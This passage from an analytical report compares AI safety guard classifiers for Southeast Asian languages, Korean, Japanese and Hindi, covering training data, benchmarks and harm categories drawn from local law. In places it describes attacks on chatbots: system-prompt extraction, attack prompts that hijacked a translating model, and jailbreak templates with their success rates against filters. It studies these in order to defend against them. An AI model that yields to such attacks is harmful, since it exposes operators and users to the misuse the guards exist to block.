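Tasawong and colleagues tested how much of their generated data the guard needed. Performance did not rise steadily between 200,000 and 600,000 examples per language, but it improved substantially at a million. The pruned set of 870,000 did about as well as the full million. Training on 200,000 examples gave a competitive average score, and the team justifies the larger set because it better covers rare and culturally specific cases. A developer with a small budget could reasonably start with 200,000 and spend the savings on native-speaker review.

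SEA-Guard also tested adding general safety data. In preliminary experiments, this improved results on general benchmarks but worsened them on Southeast Asian cultural content, so the data was left out. The final model still did well on general benchmarks without it. The paper suggests that general safety data shifts the balance of the training data towards general topics. It gives no figures, so the size of the trade-off is unknown, as is whether a smaller share of general data would have avoided it. LionGuard 2's best training mix included some public English data.

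### Comparing the four methods

| Guard | Local-language training text | Training examples | Languages | Human check of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEALGuard | Google translations of English prompts | 14,800 | 10 | None described |
| X-Guard | None for the guard, which reads messages in English translation | About 100,000 in English, plus translation pairs | 132 | None described |
| Nemotron Safety Guard | Google translations of English examples, some rewritten for each culture | 386,661, including test data | 9 | A small subset |
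| SEA-Guard | New prompts and responses from language models | About 870,000 per language | 8 | 32 native speakers, 100 examples each |

No published test covers all four guards, and they differ in base model and amount of training data as well as in method. Only the NVIDIA experiment compares two of the methods on the same base model and tests, and it found a difference of about one point between translating and rewriting. Nobody has compared generated data with translated data in this way. Tasawong and colleagues attribute the weak results of other guards on their cultural tests to translated training data, but PolyGuard, for example, also had no training data in most of the languages they tested.

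Language coverage may decide which approach developers in some countries can use. SEA-Guard leaves out Khmer and Lao because it had no benchmarks for testing in those languages. A Cambodian or Lao developer would have to make do with a translation-based guard such as SEALGuard, or generate data and find native speakers to check it. Either option would need a source of knowledge about local insults and taboos.

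### What the generating model doesn't know

For SEA-Guard, most of that knowledge came from a SEA-LION model. It wrote the prompts and apparently also labelled them, since the team used it to test the labelling method. If the model hasn't learned a Burmese slur, it won't write prompts that contain it. If the slur turns up anyway, for instance in another model's answer, ten votes may not help, because the model may make the same mistake each time. The filters don't help much either, because a prompt passes when the labelling model gives it the label it was written to have.

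SEA-LION's scores as a labeller partly support this worry. On one set of cultural prompts from SEA-SafeguardBench, its AUPRC with ten passes was 98.2 in Southeast Asian languages. On a second set, which consists of requests for content on cultural topics, it was 65.4, and forty passes raised this only to 66.5. A low AUPRC can also mean that a set contains few harmful prompts, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable. But the small gain from thirty extra passes suggests that most of the remaining errors recur from pass to pass. SEA-Guard's largest version, which was trained on similar labels, scored 61.7 on the second set.

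Native speakers found few wrong labels outside Burmese, and the grid of countries and topics makes the model cover subjects it would otherwise rarely write about. However, the reviewers saw only text the models had written, so they could catch wrong labels but not missing topics, such as a taboo absent from SEA-LION's training data.

Labeling the data with models from several companies would help if the models make different mistakes. Joshi and colleagues did this with their four voting models, and Upadhayay and Behzadan did it with their jury of models. Upadhayay and Behzadan caution, however, that two of their judges came from Meta and reflect its safety policy. A direct test would be to relabel SEA-Guard's data with unrelated models, retrain the guard, and compare the two versions on prompts from native speakers. Tasawong and colleagues report no such comparison.

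The risk is greatest when SEA-Guard protects a SEA-LION chatbot. If SEA-LION doesn't detect an insult, it may repeat it in an answer, and a guard trained on SEA-LION's labels may fail to block that answer. An operator could add a second guard with different training data, such as LionGuard 2 in Singapore, but the two guards together would block more harmless text.

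## Domestic classifiers in Korea, Japan and India

Four Korean developers have released guards since 2025. Kakao, the company behind Korea's main messaging app, published its models in May 2025. The telecoms company KT and Samsung SDS, Samsung's IT services company, followed that autumn, and MarkrAI, a smaller developer, released its own in July 2026. Some of these developers have also tested each other's guards, which provides a check on their self-reported scores.

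| Guard | Built from | Parameters | Languages | Training data | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kanana Safeguard (Kakao) | Kakao's own Kanana models | 8, 8 and 2.1 billion | Korean; the attack filter also covers English | Mostly made in-house, with some translated attack prompts | Apache 2.0 |
| SafetyGuard's binary output filter (KT) | Llama Guard 3 and a Korean version of Llama 3.1 | 8 billion | Korean | About 11,000 responses collected in-house | Public weights; the Korean model is under Meta's Llama 3.1 licence |
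| SGuard-v1 (Samsung SDS) | IBM's Granite 3.3 2B | 2 and 2 billion | Korean and English | English datasets, Korean translations and generated examples | Apache 2.0 |
| K-SafeGuard (MarkrAI) | Kakao's Kanana 1.5 8B | 8 billion | Korean | Not described on the model card | Apache 2.0 |

### Kakao's three models

Kakao (2025) announced three guards, each for a different kind of risk. Kanana Safeguard checks prompts and responses for hate, bullying, sexual content, crime, child sexual exploitation, self-harm and misinformation. Kanana Safeguard-Siren checks prompts for legal and policy risks, such as requests for medical advice or questions that are unsuitable for minors under Korean law. Kanana Safeguard-Prompt checks for attacks on the chatbot, such as an instruction to reveal its system prompt.

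In *AI's self-protection system*, Kakao explains why it trained three guard models instead of one. Detecting sexual content is very different from detecting an attack on a chatbot, and Kakao expected a model that did both to do each less well. The tasks also need different information. If a user with an injured hand asks whether to disinfect it with soju, a Korean spirit, the question alone shows that a wrong answer could cause harm. If a user suggests secretly photographing an exam paper, whether the exchange is safe may depend on the chatbot's answer. Finally, a 2.1-billion-parameter model can handle the simpler judgements and costs less to run than an 8-billion-parameter one. Kakao supports these arguments with examples but doesn't compare the three models with a single guard trained on the same data.

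Each model outputs a single token that stands for "safe" or for one category of harm. Kakao cautions that "safe" only means the text fits none of that model's categories. Kanana Safeguard could therefore pass a request for someone's personal data that Siren would flag, so an operator who installs only one of the three leaves some categories of harm unchecked.

For most of the training data, Kakao had professional labellers produce examples and then varied them, for instance by adding noise. Attack prompts were harder to obtain because the public datasets that allowed commercial use were in other languages. Kakao first asked language models to translate them, but some of the attacks worked on the translating model, which then failed to translate them. Conventional machine translation avoided this but lost subtle wording, so some prompts were no longer attacks in Korean. Kakao had a language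 model recheck the translations, then retranslated or deleted those whose labels had changed. The foreign datasets also contained few attempts to extract a system prompt, so experts wrote some and a language model generated more.

At launch, Kakao set the attack filter to favour precision over recall. It judged that blocking an ordinary user would do more damage than missing an attack, because the output filter could still catch a harmful response. A low recall score for this filter alone is therefore partly intentional, but an operator who uses it without an output filter lacks the protection Kakao was counting on.

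Kakao measured the guards on its own Korean tests, with items at four levels of difficulty. The model-hosting company Featherless reports in *Kanana Safeguard 8B* that the main guard has an F1 of 94.6 on Kakao's internal test, higher than Llama Guard 3, ShieldGemma or GPT-4o. On Siren's test, according to Featherless' *Kanana Safeguard-Siren*, Siren scores 92.6, GPT-4o 86.2, Llama Guard 3 69.2 and ShieldGemma 65.2. ShieldGemma's lower score is weak evidence of its ability in Korean, because its harm categories don't include professional advice, personal information or intellectual property, so it would miss many of these items in English too.

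### A Korean guard made by addition

KT first made a Korean guard without any training. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Guard Vector*, subtracted the parameters of Llama 3.1 from those of Llama Guard 3, which Meta had made by fine-tuning that model. They then added the difference to a version of Llama 3.1 that the games company NCSoft had adapted to Korean:

Korean guard = Korean model + (Llama Guard 3 − Llama 3.1)

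Lee and colleagues' vector works the same way as the chat vector that Huang and colleagues used to restore refusals, except that it transfers the ability to classify text. The method requires models with the same architecture. Lee and colleagues left the Korean model's token embeddings, output layer and normalisation parameters unchanged.

They went on to train the guard on Korean responses labelled safe or unsafe. They tested it on a private set of 7,342 responses and on Kor Ethical QA, a public set of 29,146 answers, half of them unsafe:

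| Guard | F1 on KT's private test | F1 on Kor Ethical QA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 82.1 | 83.3 |
| Korean model plus vector, no training | 91.6 | 94.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 with Korean training | 96.3 | 94.2 |
| Korean model plus vector, with Korean training | 98.4 | 97.8 |
| Kanana Safeguard | 93.5 | 80.2 |

On the private test, the guard made by adding the vector to the Korean model caught 85% of unsafe responses, compared with 70% for Llama Guard 3. Both flagged less than 1% of safe responses. After Korean training, the advantage over Llama Guard shrank to two points on that test and less than four on the other. The vector is therefore most useful to developers who have no labelled data, since those who can label about ten thousand responses may do nearly as well by fine-tuning Llama Guard directly.

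The result also depends on the Korean model. When Lee and colleagues at KT used a different Korean version of Llama 3.1, the untrained guard scored 87.4 on Kor Ethical QA, only four points above Llama Guard 3. They also tried ShieldGemma's vector on a Korean version of Gemma 2. F1 on a machine-translated WildGuardMix test rose from 35.1 to 45.4, a large gain but still a poor score.

The guard is part of a system called SafetyGuard. According to KT's *Responsible AI Technical Report* (2025), the system also has an input filter for attacks and a second, smaller output filter with 280 million parameters. The second output filter rates violence, sexual content, self-harm and hate on a scale of 0 to 3, so an operator can set a different limit for each category. KT trained it first on clear cases at the ends of the scale and then on borderline ones, which raised F1 by about 5%. Only the larger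 output filter is open, so anyone who downloads it will need an input filter from elsewhere.

KT also helped Microsoft improve the Korean version of its commercial filter, Azure AI Content Safety, by building Korean data and aligning the labelling guidelines. KT reports that F1 rose by 49.05% in internal tests. How good the filter became is unclear without the starting score, since a rise of that size would take F1 from 40 to about 60, or from 60 to about 89.

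### Checking a response as it appears

KT's guard checks a chatbot's response after every 100 characters, each time covering all the text so far, and the system stops the response if any check classifies it as unsafe. Chatbots usually display a response while they are still generating it, so an output filter that waits for the complete text must either delay the whole response or let the user read it before the check.

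A developer whose guard will check responses in growing pieces should also train it on growing pieces. Lee and colleagues did this, labeling each piece of an unsafe response as safe if it ended before the harmful part began and as unsafe otherwise. For comparison, they trained another version on complete responses only. On KT's private test, that version wrongly flagged 0.9% of safe responses when it read them whole and 39.0% when it checked them in pieces. The version trained on pieces wrongly flagged 0.8% and 1.1%.

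Most of the rise to 39% must come from the guard misjudging unfinished text. For example, the start of a refusal may repeat the harmful request, and only the next sentence makes clear that the chatbot won't help. Repeated checks also give a guard more chances to make a mistake, but this explains little of the rise. The responses in this test were short and needed about two and a half checks each on average, so a guard that wrongly flagged 0.9% of safe texts at each check, independently, would stop only a little over 2% of safe responses.

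Kanana Safeguard, which KT tested without retraining, also did worse when it checked responses in pieces. On KT's private test, it flagged 12.9% of safe responses this way, compared with 1.9% when it read them whole. A developer's score on complete responses may therefore be a poor predictor of how often the guard will interrupt a live chat.

When KT's trained guard caught an unsafe response, it did so on average 49% of the way through, so a service that displays text immediately will already have shown the user about half of the response. The guard caught responses this late partly because many test responses were so short that even the first check came well into them. A service could hold back each piece of text until the guard has checked it, but this would add a short delay.

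Lee and colleagues added training examples to reduce over-blocking, such as an answer on how to gut a fish and another on making a festival crowd "burn" with excitement. In a test set of only 108 harmless responses, KT's guard then passed 107 (99.1%) when it read each one whole. Llama Guard 3 also passed 107, without any Korean training. A version of KT's guard trained without the added examples passed 98, but it was also trained on complete responses instead of pieces, so the experiment doesn't show how much the examples helped.

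### Samsung's two small filters

Samsung SDS wanted a guard that needs little memory, so its researchers built two filters from IBM's Granite 3.3 2B, which supports 12 languages (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2025, *SGuard-v1*). ContentFilter checks prompts and responses for five broad groups of harm. JailbreakFilter checks prompts for attempts to get round a model's safeguards. The researchers trained and tested both filters in English and Korean, and they don't claim reliable results in Granite's other languages.

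Most of ContentFilter's data comes from WildGuardMix and Aegis, two English datasets that the team translated into Korean. Ordinary translation sometimes reversed the meaning of a harmful text. For example, "How can I make someone feel insecure?" became a Korean question about how to keep someone from feeling insecure. The team therefore had a large language model compare each translation with its original and correct any differences in meaning.

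The team also needed more harmful examples, so it combined the setting of a harmless prompt with the intent of a harmful one. In one case, it combined a question about the safety of a rusty mountain bike brake with a message about self-harm to produce a question about injuring people with a broken brake cable. Such examples should make the guard less likely to classify a prompt as safe just because it mentions bicycles. But they cover everyday subjects and don't add local slurs or taboos unless the original texts contain them.

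A language model relabelled about 500,000 examples, and the team dropped those where the new label conflicted with the existing one. The final set had about 400,000.

JailbreakFilter was trained in two stages, first on about a million public prompts whose labels the team had not checked, and then on 5,400 carefully prepared prompts covering 60 kinds of attack. In the second stage, the instruction to the model alternated between putting helpfulness first and putting safety first. The team also deliberately mislabelled some examples. Under the helpfulness instruction, 10% of attacks were labelled "harmless" and 2% of harmless prompts were labelled "attack". Under the safety instruction, the percentages were reversed. The aim was to stop the filter from memorising particular attack wordings.

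Lee and colleagues at Samsung SDS report that ContentFilter averaged an F1 of 83 on five public tests in English, compared with 79 for Qwen3Guard 4B, 76 for Kanana Safeguard and 62 for Llama Guard 4. ContentFilter's lead over Qwen3Guard comes from one test, HarmfulQA, on which ContentFilter scored 92 and Qwen3Guard 59. On the other four tests, Qwen3Guard averaged 84 and ContentFilter 81. Qwen3Guard's AUPRC on HarmfulQA was 94, close to ContentFilter's 98, so Qwen3Guard ranked the prompts well and mostly needed a lower threshold.

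In Korean, ContentFilter scored 90.0 on Samsung's private tests, Kanana Safeguard 89.6 and Llama Guard 4 82.7. The 0.4-point difference between the two Korean guards is too small to justify choosing one over the other. Memory is a better reason to choose ContentFilter, which used 6.4 gigabytes compared with 16.4 for Kanana Safeguard.

The team also attacked the guards with prompts of increasing complexity, from plain harmful requests to altered jailbreak templates padded with distracting text. These are the shares of Korean attacks that succeeded:

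| Guards in use | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three Kanana Safeguard models | 18.3% | 7.8% | 99.7% |
| ContentFilter alone | 7.3% | 30.1% | 99.6% |
| ContentFilter and JailbreakFilter | 7.3% | 1.3% | 0.5% |

Type 3 attacks, apparently the most complex, defeated ContentFilter almost every time, and adding JailbreakFilter stopped nearly all of them. This supports Kakao's view that attacks need a separate filter, even though Kakao's own attack filter made almost no difference in this test. But Samsung's attack tool is private and may use templates that resemble JailbreakFilter's training data. The test also seems to count attacks that get past the prompt filters. If so, it leaves out the output check that Kakao relied on when it chose precision over recall.

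On three Korean jailbreak tests, JailbreakFilter missed 19% of attacks on average and wrongly flagged 8% of harmless prompts. Kakao's attack filter, which favors precision, missed 40% and still wrongly flagged 28%. On ordinary questions from general benchmarks, false alarm rates were much lower, at 1% and 5% respectively. One of the jailbreak tests comes from the same public source as some of JailbreakFilter's training data, and a second is Samsung's own. On the third, StrongREJECT, JailbreakFilter still outperformed Kakao's filter, with an F1 of 79 compared with 59.

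### Idioms that look harmful

MarkrAI built K-SafeGuard to stop guards from flagging harmless Korean phrases such as "murder smile", which means a charming smile, and *mayak gimbap* ("drug gimbap"), a rice roll so tasty that it is supposed to be addictive. MarkrAI says many existing Korean guards flag such phrases because they learned from translated English data.

Korean guards trained on translated data existed before Kakao's. Featherless' *KoSafeGuard 8b 0503* describes one trained on a Korean translation of an English safety dataset. Heegyu Kim made another by fine-tuning a Korean version of Llama 3.2, according to Featherless' *llama 3.2 3B wildguard ko 2410* (2024). An English dataset probably contains few harmless sentences in which "drug" is part of a snack's name, so a guard trained on its translation may learn that the word usually signals harm.

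The model card *ksafeguard-8b* describes a guard that MarkrAI fine-tuned from Kakao's Kanana 1.5 8B. For each exchange, the guard labels whether the prompt is harmful, whether the chatbot refused, and whether the response is harmful. The refusal label helps an operator find out whether the chatbot or the filter is turning away harmless requests. If a user asks where to buy good drug gimbap, a Korean snack, and the chatbot refuses, the guard should label the prompt harmless and the response a refusal.

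MarkrAI also made a test for over-blocking, K-OverRefusal. K-SafeGuard wrongly flagged 12.4% of the test's safe prompts, the lowest rate among the public guards MarkrAI compared. The next lowest was 31.4%, for the English guard WildGuard. Even at K-SafeGuard's rate, about one in eight safe prompts in the test would go unanswered. The rate in ordinary use should be lower, because most messages don't contain phrases like those in the test.

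A classifier can reduce false positives simply by passing more prompts, so its false positive rate needs to be read alongside F1. WildGuard had the second-lowest false positive rate but also the lowest F1 on the test, 59.7, so it must have missed many harmful prompts. K-SafeGuard had the highest F1, 91.7, so it did not reduce false positives simply by passing everything. Kanana Safeguard's F1 was 74.5.

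MarkrAI criticises other guards for training on translated text, but its own other results come from Korean translations of English tests. On WildGuardMix, K-SafeGuard has an F1 of 95.4 on prompts and 91.7 on responses, compared with 80.4 and 80.0 for Kanana Safeguard. The model card doesn't describe the training data, so it is unclear whether K-SafeGuard trained on text from the same collections, which would give it an advantage.

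The results for Kim's guard also show how much scores can vary between reports. Featherless lists an F1 of 80.1 on WildJailbreak for the October 2024 version, while MarkrAI lists 96.7 for a guard with the same name apart from the date. MarkrAI may have tested a later version, or the two tests may use different translations or samples. Copying a score from one report into another's table could therefore change the ranking.

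### One guard on many tests

Kanana Safeguard has the most outside results of the Korean guards. KT, Samsung SDS and MarkrAI all compared it with their own models. Mozilla.ai, which maintains software for running different guards, published its own measurements in *Kanana Safeguard*. These are some of the results for the main model:

| Tester and test | Language | F1 | Safe items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
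| Kakao, private test | Korean | 94.6 | Not given |
| KT, private test | Korean | 93.5 | 1.9% |
| Samsung SDS, private tests | Korean | 89.6 | Not given |
| KT, Kor Ethical QA | Korean | 80.2 | 48.0% |
| KT, 108 harmless responses | Korean | Not applicable | 24.1% |
| MarkrAI, WildGuardMix prompts | Korean (translated) | 80.4 | Not given |
| Mozilla.ai, WildGuardMix | English | 86.3 | Not given |
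| Mozilla.ai, XSTest | English | Not applicable | 49.2% |
| Mozilla.ai, OR-Bench | English | Not applicable | 59.3% |

Outside tests confirm that the guard can detect a lot of harmful Korean text. On Kor Ethical QA, it caught 99.1% of unsafe answers when it read them in full, compared with 96.0% for KT's guard. But it also flagged nearly half of the safe answers, which raises doubts about over-blocking. Its high flagging rates on XSTest and OR-Bench suggest that it relies heavily on alarming words, at least in English, which is not its main language. They don't mean that it would block half of all ordinary messages, because those benchmarks consist partly or wholly of harmless prompts that look harmful.

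KT may have contributed to the false alarms by giving the guards the chatbot's response without the user's question. Kakao designed Kanana Safeguard to judge a response in the context of the conversation, and a sentence that declines to help with theft may be harder to interpret without the request. But the guard flagged only 1.9% of safe responses on KT's private test under the same conditions, so the wording or labels of the public dataset must also play a part.

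Outside results can differ even on the same public test. Mozilla.ai measured an F1 of 77.3 on OpenAI's moderation test, while Samsung SDS measured 73. A gap of a few points between two guards in different reports may therefore come from differences in test set-up.

Every developer's guard came first on its own private Korean test. This can happen without dishonesty, because a developer uses the same definitions of harm, and often the same annotators and style of prompt, for both its training data and its test. KT, for example, counts a chatbot's claim to have feelings as a harm and includes that category in both. A guard from another company would label such a claim safe and score lower on KT's test.

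Rivals can't train on a private test, which is an advantage, but outsiders also can't check its labels or see how many items are easy or near-duplicates of training examples. For its Korean content tests, Samsung SDS doesn't report the ratio of safe to harmful items, which affects F1. A private score is therefore most useful for comparing versions of the same guard on the same definitions and test items, such as KT's guard with and without Korean training.

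Three of the four developers compete with Kakao or with one another, so their outside tests are not fully neutral. None of these comparisons includes all four guards. An agency can run that comparison itself, because all four have public weights and fit on one large graphics card. It would need several hundred of its own users' messages, labelled by Korean speakers, with enough harmless ones to measure over-blocking.

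### AssurAI and KSAFE-MM

Two recent Korean benchmarks could make comparisons more neutral, but Kakao and KT have used them to test language models rather than guards. One of them, AssurAI, has 9,560 items in 35 risk categories. The Telecommunications Technology Association, the university KAIST and Kakao developed it for Korea's science ministry, as The Asia Business Daily reported in *Kakao's Lightweight AI Model 'Kanana-2' Outperforms Google and Alibaba in Safety Evaluation*.

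In August 2026, Kakao ran AssurAI, a test it helped build, on two of its small Kanana-2 models. Both scored 0.70 overall, compared with 0.66 to 0.68 for Gemma models of similar size and 0.58 to 0.62 for Qwen models. A language model judged the answers. The scores measure how safely Kanana-2 responds without a guard.

KT released KSAFE-MM with Korea University in June 2026. It has 14,135 items, each pairing an image with a Korean text. Its subjects include rental fraud and the dispute with Japan over the Dokdo islands, according to The Asia Business Daily's *KT Unveils Korea-Specific AI Benchmark Covering Rental Fraud and Dokdo Dispute*. In *KSAFE-MM* (2026), Kim, An and colleagues report that they adapted 1,650 items from an English benchmark and built the other 12,485 from Korean topics. They needed the second part because only 8–10% of the English prompts depended on culture, so adapting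 those prompts left most of the test unchanged.

The Korean part draws on a list of 98 major social issues and on Korean online communities. Gemini 3 Pro generated 550 topics, and people removed 17 invalid ones. Other models generated the questions and ten jailbreak versions of each. Results differ widely across 12 multimodal models, which accept images as well as text. On the Korean part, Naver's HyperCLOVA X THINK gave harmful answers to 10.4% of items but refused 51.0%, while Google's Gemma 3 27B gave harmful answers to 48.6% and refused 13.3%. The items are not all equally harmful, so some of the refusals may be unnecessary.

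A developer could adapt KSAFE-MM to test an output filter by collecting the models' answers and having Korean speakers label them. Using the existing verdicts would be risky because they come from two language models, which Kim and colleagues found agreed with human annotators on 81.3% of a sample of 300 responses. A very accurate guard would be marked wrong whenever those verdicts were wrong. The text guards from Kakao, KT and Samsung SDS would also struggle as input filters on KSAFE-MM, because part of the meaning is in the image.

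### Japan and India

Operators of Japanese chatbots can use chakoshi, NTT's Japanese-language guardrail, and customise its harm categories. They can also build a guard from publicly available components, as KT's researchers did by adding Llama Guard 3's vector to Swallow, a version of Llama 3.1 adapted to Japanese. The combined model had no Japanese safety training, but it scored an F1 of 80.7 on LLM-jp Toxicity Dataset v2, an open set of 3,847 Japanese texts, compared with 73.4 for Llama Guard 3.

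This is encouraging for a small developer, since anyone can download the models and repeat the test. But the guard's score is well below what KT reached in Korean after further training, and the researchers report only F1 for Japanese, so the rate of over-blocking is unknown. Lee and colleagues also counted as unsafe both texts that are toxic and texts that contain a toxic expression, which the dataset labels separately. If the second group includes harmless quotations, a guard that correctly allowed them would score lower.

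Among Indian languages, guards built abroad mostly cover Hindi, which Llama Guard 3, PolyGuard and NVIDIA's guard all support. SEA-Guard includes Tamil because people also speak it in Singapore and Malaysia. Academic classifiers such as UnityAI-Guard detect toxic text in several Indian languages. This is a narrower task than guarding a chatbot, because a polite request for help with fraud contains no toxic words.

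Hindi is also harder to classify because many people type it in Latin letters instead of Devanagari, its standard script, and mix it with English. Romanised Hindi has no fixed spelling, so the word for "no" may appear as *nahi*, *nahin* or *nhi*. A model's tokeniser splits these forms differently from one another and from the Devanagari word. A guard trained mostly on formal translations may therefore detect a threat in Devanagari but miss the same threat in a romanised text message. Developers can measure this by comparing recall and false alarms on the same test prompts written in both scripts and in a natural mixture with English. The romanised prompts should use the spellings people actually type, because automatic transliteration tends to be more regular than real messages.

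The countries also differ in what an outsider can examine. Korea's four developers have published their guards but keep much of their training and test data private. For Japanese, the experiment with Swallow used only public models and an open test set, so its result is easier to check than most of the Korean scores. For Hindi, an operator can download several general guards and inspect much of PolyGuard's source data.

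## Harm categories drawn from local law and custom

A guard that handles Korean or Singlish well may still let through text that breaks local law, because none of its categories covers that text. Most developers publish a list of categories, and some also publish definitions or the instructions they gave to labellers. These documents show what the developer meant the guard to catch, but its actual behaviour sometimes differs.

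### Three lists side by side

Meta based Llama Guard 3's categories on a list of hazards from MLCommons, an industry consortium that runs AI benchmarks. GovTech wrote its own six categories for LionGuard 2, although Tan and colleagues say developers can map each label to the MLCommons list. Kakao divides eleven categories between Kanana Safeguard and Kanana Safeguard-Siren.

| Harm | Llama Guard 3 | LionGuard 2 | Kanana Safeguard and Siren |
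|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | One category | Two levels: discriminatory remarks, hate speech | One category |
| Insults and bullying | Defamation only | Insults | Bullying |
| Violence and crime | Violent, non-violent and sex crimes; indiscriminate weapons | Violence; illegal conduct | Crime |
| Child sexual exploitation | Own category | Part of sexual content and illegal conduct | Own category |
| Sexual content | One category | Two levels: unsuitable for minors, explicit | One category |
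| Self-harm | One category | Two levels: thoughts, actions | One category |
| False information | Elections only | None | Misinformation |
| Professional advice | Own category | None | Siren |
| Privacy | Own category | None | Siren |
| Intellectual property | Own category | None | Siren |
| Questions unsuitable for minors | None | Sexual content only | Siren |
| Legal but socially condemned conduct | None | Misconduct, Level 1 | None |

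The table leaves out Llama Guard's category for abuse of code interpreters. All three lists include hate, crime, sexual content and self-harm. LionGuard 2 has the shortest list, and an agency that uses only LionGuard 2 has no category for requests for legal advice or for a neighbour's medical records.

Three of the four categories Siren adds to Kanana Safeguard are not specifically Korean. Professional advice, personal information and intellectual property all have close counterparts in Llama Guard. The fourth category covers questions that minors should not ask under Korea's Juvenile Protection Act. Korean law may also determine what counts as personal information, for example, but Kakao names a statute only for the fourth category.

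Singapore's additions are easier to trace, because Tan and colleagues published the instructions they gave to the labelling models. The instructions define hateful content using a list of protected traits. Race, religion, descent and place of birth come from Article 12 of Singapore's Constitution. Age, gender, marital status, family responsibilities and disability come from the Tripartite Guidelines on Fair Employment Practices, which were written for employers but which GovTech chose to apply to forum comments and chatbot messages. The instructions introduce the combined list with the words "for our purposes".

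Neither document lists sexual orientation, so under the instructions, the models should label a slur against gay people as an insult instead of hateful content. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) puts sexual orientation under hate in its guidelines for seven Southeast Asian countries, including Singapore. The slur is unsafe under both definitions, but an operator using LionGuard 2 to block hate and allow insults would let it through. LionGuard 2's insults category also has no severity levels to separate mild insults from extreme ones.

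LionGuard 2 accounts for custom through its misconduct category. Level 2 covers activities that are illegal under Singapore law. Level 1 covers advocating, or explaining how to engage in, behaviour that people condemn on ethical or social grounds even if it is legal. The labelling instructions don't list such behaviour, so the labelling models had to infer what Singaporeans condemn. The models also had to label inappropriate text as misconduct if it fitted no other category.

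### Criticism and insult of the Thai monarchy

Tasawong and colleagues' guidelines include a category for taboos "by law or culture", which treats breaking the law and breaking custom as the same kind of harm. An operator might need to separate them, for example when classifying text about the Thai monarchy. Tasawong and colleagues explain in a footnote that insulting the royal family has legal consequences, while criticising it is legal but seems inappropriate to some Thais. They cite no statute or court ruling for this, so an operator would need a Thai lawyer to explain how the law distinguishes insult from criticism.

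A guard with one category for offending the monarchy would probably block both illegal insults and lawful criticism. A guard with no such category could let through an insult that exposes the operator to prosecution. Even if a guard separates insults from criticism, someone must decide how it should handle lawful criticism that upsets people.

Native speakers disagree about what is harmful under local law and custom. For one part of SEA-SafeguardBench, Tasawong and colleagues listed things that people should not do in each country and generated prompts that ask a chatbot to encourage such an act, explain how to do it or present it as proper. GPT-4o wrote the responses, and four annotators labelled each prompt and response. The annotators disagreed more about cultural content than about generic harms. For example, some considered criticism of the Thai royal family safe, while others considered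 it unsafe.

The team hired 50 annotators, all university students who had passed an English test, and 15 of them spoke Thai. Older Thais, or those who had not been to university, might have judged different content harmful.

### The "sensitive" label

To handle such cases, Tasawong and colleagues added a third label, "sensitive", for text that might upset or conflict with a group without harming anyone. One example in their guidelines is a request for help with a letter to the king of Thailand that criticises the Thai government. A text received the label if most annotators chose it, or if no label had a clear majority. A prompt that two annotators called safe and two called harmful was therefore labelled "sensitive", even though no annotator had chosen that label.

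About half the prompts in this part of the benchmark are sensitive. The share ranges from 37% for Thailand to 70% for the Tamil prompts about Singapore, though differences between groups of annotators may explain some of this variation.

Most guards label text only as safe or harmful, so Tasawong and colleagues had to convert the third label, "sensitive", to one of these before scoring the guards. They counted sensitive prompts as safe because these prompts are not harmful in themselves and the chatbot can still answer them with care. They counted sensitive responses as harmful because a response may contain risky or ambiguous content, and nothing after the output filter can correct it.

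Suppose a Thai student asks for an essay on whether the monarchy should have less influence in politics. If annotators would label the request sensitive, a guard that follows this rule lets it through. The guard might then pass a balanced essay as safe but block a lawful, one-sided essay as sensitive. In the benchmark, 1,586 prompt-response pairs have a sensitive prompt. The response is safe in 742 of them, sensitive in 830 and harmful in 14, so a guard that followed the rule perfectly would block 53% of the responses.

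This is a cautious policy for a public agency and probably too strict for a newspaper or a university. It also affects how to read the scores, because about 85% of the responses that a guard is supposed to flag in this part of the benchmark are sensitive and 15% are harmful. A guard may score badly because it lacks cultural knowledge or because its developer chose to allow controversial text.

Adjusting the threshold is unlikely to fix this, because the three guard models that Tasawong and colleagues examined usually scored sensitive text as clearly safe or clearly harmful, rather than somewhere in between.

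### What comes with an imported guard

An operator who downloads a foreign guard also adopts its developer's definition of harm. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard has a category called "Politically Sensitive Topics", which the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* defines more narrowly than the name suggests. The category covers provable falsehoods about public figures, past events or government actions that someone deliberately invents or spreads and that could mislead the public or harm society. Under this definition, an accurate account of a protest is safe even if it embarrasses a government.

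Qwen3Guard appears to flag more than its definition covers. In *TWGuard*, Chu, Wang and Huang (2026) tested it on 665 prompts, mainly from Taiwanese chatbot conversations and forum posts. They work for the Taiwanese telecoms company Chunghwa Telecom and built a rival guard. In strict mode, Qwen3Guard wrongly flagged 21 safe prompts, 18 of them about politics. One of these asked the chatbot to play Tsai Ing-wen, then Taiwan's president, and give a neutral statement on the war in Ukraine and what it could mean for Taiwan. The annotators considered this legitimate civic discussion.

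Several versions of Alibaba's own Qwen models labelled much of the training data, so any political caution in those models could have passed into the guard. Individual prompts may have been flagged for other reasons, however. Chu and colleagues report that Qwen3Guard flagged the request to play the president but do not give the category. The guard may have reacted to the role-play, since it also has a category for jailbreaks.

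An operator can reduce the problem by using loose mode, which treats controversial text as safe, but loose mode also misses more harmful text. Chu and colleagues found that strict mode had about three times the false positive rate of loose mode, so roughly two-thirds of the prompts that strict mode wrongly flagged must have had the controversial label. *ShieldLM* (2024) used such a label for politics before Qwen3Guard did, and its controversial cases included opinions about disputed policies and public figures.

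The Qwen team's own political test doesn't show how broad the category is. On its 1,412 Chinese prompts, Qwen3Guard 8B has an F1 of 88.6 in strict mode, while most of the other guards score below 20. Those guards may have missed dangerous falsehoods, or they may have passed ordinary political talk that the Qwen team labels harmful. The team reports F1 scores but not false positive rates, which would help separate the two explanations.

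The written list in *SingGuard* (2026) has a much broader political category, which includes advocacy "aimed at fundamentally changing or overthrowing an existing political system", distorted accounts of sensitive historical events, and "malicious caricature" of public officials. A peaceful campaign to turn a monarchy into a republic would fit the first description, and a newspaper cartoon might fit the last. SingGuard adapts to an operator's policy, so an operator who reads the list can leave these items out.

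### Guards that take a written policy

A guard that follows a policy supplied at run time lets the operator make these choices without retraining. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight model with 20 billion parameters released in October 2025, takes a policy and a text as input and reasons about whether the text violates the policy. The policy can be about almost anything. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (2026), for example, used the model to look for prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in a text to take control of a chatbot.

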